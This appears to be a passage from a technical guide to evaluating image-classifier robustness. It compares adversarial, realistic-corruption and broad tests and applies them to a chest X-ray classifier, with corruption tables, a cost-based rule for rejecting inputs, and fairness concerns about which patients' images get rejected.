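The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets with two kinds of adversarial training. The researchers ranked the 80 combinations of network and training method on clean pictures, common corruptions and attacks under three norms. The rankings had an average correlation of about 0.80 (0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones). On two of the datasets, the best combination exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in all five conditions.

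This shows that one network can have several kinds of resistance. The study can't establish whether adversarial training produces them all, because every combination used adversarial training and there were no ordinarily trained networks for comparison. The correlation measure also ignores signs, so it would count two rankings in exactly opposite order as perfect agreement. An engineer who needs a network to resist both attacks and fog still has to test for both.

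### Worst-case, realistic or broad tests

A proof that a network withstands the most harmful change within some limit also covers every milder one, as supporters of worst-case tests argue, but it guarantees only a minimum accuracy. Suppose network A is right on 60 per cent of photographs under the worst permitted change and 75 per cent under ordinary blur within the same limit, while network B scores 40 and 90 per cent. B is the better choice for someone who faces only blur. Many ordinary corruptions also lie outside the limit because, as Kireev and colleagues note, fog or blur changes the pixels far more than the usual perturbations do.

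The argument also fails as advice on training. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) trained networks to read road signs in bad weather. Those trained on mild weather did better in mild weather, while those trained on the most severe weather did better in extreme weather. Adversarial training has the same problem. In the comparison of 55 models, a ResNet-152 trained with perturbations of up to 16/255 was right 41.0 per cent of the time under attacks of 4/255, compared with 46.7 per cent for one trained at 4/255. Under attacks of 8/255 the order was reversed. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also found that adversarially trained networks do substantially worse when attacks differ in size from those used in training.

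In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) argue for putting realistic corruptions first, because natural degradation often lowers accuracy by 30 to 40 per cent and is more likely than an attack. They treat such corruption as a rare event within the distribution the network should handle, such as snow in Florida. A test can deliberately include many of these rare events, so that good average accuracy in ordinary conditions does not hide failures on them.

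The weakness of this position is that an attacker can choose a corruption that has never happened by accident. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studied networks that compare satellite images from different dates, and found that optimised attacks caused failures that simple disturbances did not. The paper adds that surviving its attacks would not show that a network resists natural corruption, so neither test can replace the other.

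Others argue for testing broadly, because a network can do well on a single test for the wrong reason. Images of handwritten digits consist mostly of pixels close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), so a network can resist changes of up to 0.3 by rounding each pixel. A pixel at 0.1 that an attacker raises to 0.4 still rounds to 0, but if the whole picture brightens by 0.6, the pixel rises to 0.7 and rounds to 1. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that found this rounding in one adversarially trained network. They tested three adversarially trained networks, which made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors on MNIST-C as an ordinary one.

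Spratling tested networks on five kinds of input and let them reject inputs they were not confident about. A result counted as correct if the network gave the right label, or if it rejected an input it would have mislabelled. The table gives the percentage of correct results for small networks trained on CIFAR-10. PixMix, one of the training methods, blends photographs with altered copies and fractal patterns.

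| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown objects | Meaningless pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7 | 78.9 | 1.2 | 39.0 | 26.6 | 48.1 |
| Adversarial | 84.8 | 77.8 | 58.3 | 17.4 | 2.2 | 48.1 |
| PixMix | 94.4 | 89.0 | 2.1 | 73.3 | 97.2 | 71.2 |

Every method fails badly on at least one kind of input, and anyone using a broad test still has to decide which kinds matter. Ordinary and adversarial training have the same average score, although their strengths are quite different. The average also gives meaningless pictures the same weight as corrupted ones, which is of little use to a hospital whose scanners never produce random blobs.

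A network should mainly be made to resist realistic corruptions, because they cause most of the foreseeable harm. Testing it on a few dissimilar corruptions that were kept out of training shows whether it can also handle unexpected ones. Worst-case tests are worth running where somebody could gain from a mistake, or where a single mistake would be disastrous.

### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose three hospitals want a network to detect several findings, including pneumothorax, in chest X-rays. A program extracted the training labels from radiologists' written reports. The images come from several fixed scanners and from portable ones that staff bring to patients too ill to stand. The network also receives the patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, which staff often leave blank.

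The hospitals first have to define the right answer, for example as what a panel of radiologists sees in an uncorrupted image. Reports are an imperfect substitute because a doctor may write "unchanged since yesterday" without naming a finding, or use the patient's history to infer a disease that the image does not show. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) cites earlier work on this discrepancy between report labels and image labels.

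| Corruption | Statistical model | Test | Measure reported | Include or drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from reports | Label noise that depends on the finding and the image | Radiologists relabel a random training sample and the whole test set from the images | Label error rate and network accuracy for each finding | Include: the errors affect both training and scoring |
| Differences between scanners | Batch effect | Train without one scanner, then test on it | AUROC for each scanner | Include: every image comes from some scanner |
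| Noise from a low X-ray dose | Random errors in every pixel | Add noise at levels measured on the hospitals' scanners | Fall in AUROC for each finding | Include while radiologists can still read the image |
| Blur from movement | Random blur of the whole image | Blur images in steps and have radiologists read them too | Accuracy if the sign is visible, rejection rate if it is not | Include mild blur; reject images with strong blur |
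| Blank fields | Missing entries, probably not at random | Blank fields at random, then in the pattern seen in emergencies | Accuracy for each pattern | Include: blanks are common |
| Mistyped fields | Cellwise contamination | Swap the ages of pairs of patients | Share of predictions that change | Include: the test is cheap |
| Mirrored image | None, because the right answer changes | Mirror some images | Share that the system flags | Drop as something to ignore: the side of a finding matters |
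| Planted training records | Strong contamination | Plant marked images and retrain | Attack success rate and clean accuracy | Drop if only trusted staff can add records |
| Small changes chosen to cause mistakes | Worst case within a norm | AutoAttack and an attack designed for this network | Accuracy under attack | Drop if images go straight from scanner to network |

The last two decisions depend on who has access to the data. If the hospitals later accept training images from outside, the test should include planted records. If an insurer uses the same network on files that clinics submit, the test should also include deliberately chosen changes, since a clinic might profit from a false finding. The test should never include fog or snow, even if they appear often in benchmarks.

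In the scanner test, a low AUROC on portable images could mean that the network has learned to treat the look of those images as a sign of disease, because portable scanners are used on the sickest patients. It could also mean that these patients are harder to diagnose. To separate these explanations, staff can X-ray the same plastic test object on every machine, measure how the images differ, and apply that difference to images from the fixed scanners. The original and altered images show the same patients, so any loss of accuracy comes from the scanner.

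Corruptions also occur together. A bedside image may be noisy and blurred and arrive with blank fields. In *DecisionRobust*, combining types of image corruption increased failures on all five models, so the hospitals should test these corruptions together as well as separately.

### When to reject an input

If blur has hidden the place where a pneumothorax would show, the most useful output is a request for another image. More generally, let p be the probability that a prediction is right, L the cost of an error and c the cost of passing the case to a person. Rejecting is cheaper on average when

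(1 − p)L > c.

If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a radiologist's reading, a diagnostic system should refer a case to a radiologist whenever its prediction has less than a 95 per cent chance of being right. C. K. Chow analysed this type of rule in 1970.

The rule requires the true probability, and corrupted inputs often make a network overconfident. Suppose the network gives an average probability of 97 per cent on noisy images but is right on only 85 per cent. The system would accept most of them, with an average loss of 0.15 × 20 = 3 readings each, compared with one for a rejection. The hospitals should therefore check the network's probabilities on images with the noise they expect, and correct those probabilities before applying the rule.

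A stricter threshold can help a great deal. The threshold in the table of Spratling's results accepted 99 per cent of the clean photographs that the network classified correctly. Lowering that share to 95 per cent raised the ordinary network's score on unknown objects from 39.0 to 74.6 per cent and reduced its score on clean photographs only from 94.7 to 93.2. Spratling used one threshold for all kinds of input, as a deployed system must. Many published tests choose a separate threshold for each set of unknown objects, which makes rejection look more reliable than it is.

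Some measures count any rejection of an adversarially changed input as a success, so a network can score well by rejecting pictures with changes that nobody would notice. Spratling's measure avoids this by counting a rejection as correct only if the prediction would have been wrong, but a network that was wrong about everything and rejected everything would still score 100 per cent. A report should therefore give, for each corruption, the share of inputs the network rejects and its error rate on those it accepts.

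Rejecting an input helps only if a person or a better system can take over in time. A car in fog cannot wait for a person to identify the sign ahead, though it can slow down. Rejections may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose the X-ray system rejects 2 per cent of images from fixed scanners and 30 per cent from portable ones, which produce a tenth of all images and are used for patients too ill to stand. The overall rejection rate is only 4.8 per cent, but more than 60 per cent of the rejected images come from these patients. Radiologists need to read those images first, or the patients in most danger will wait longest.
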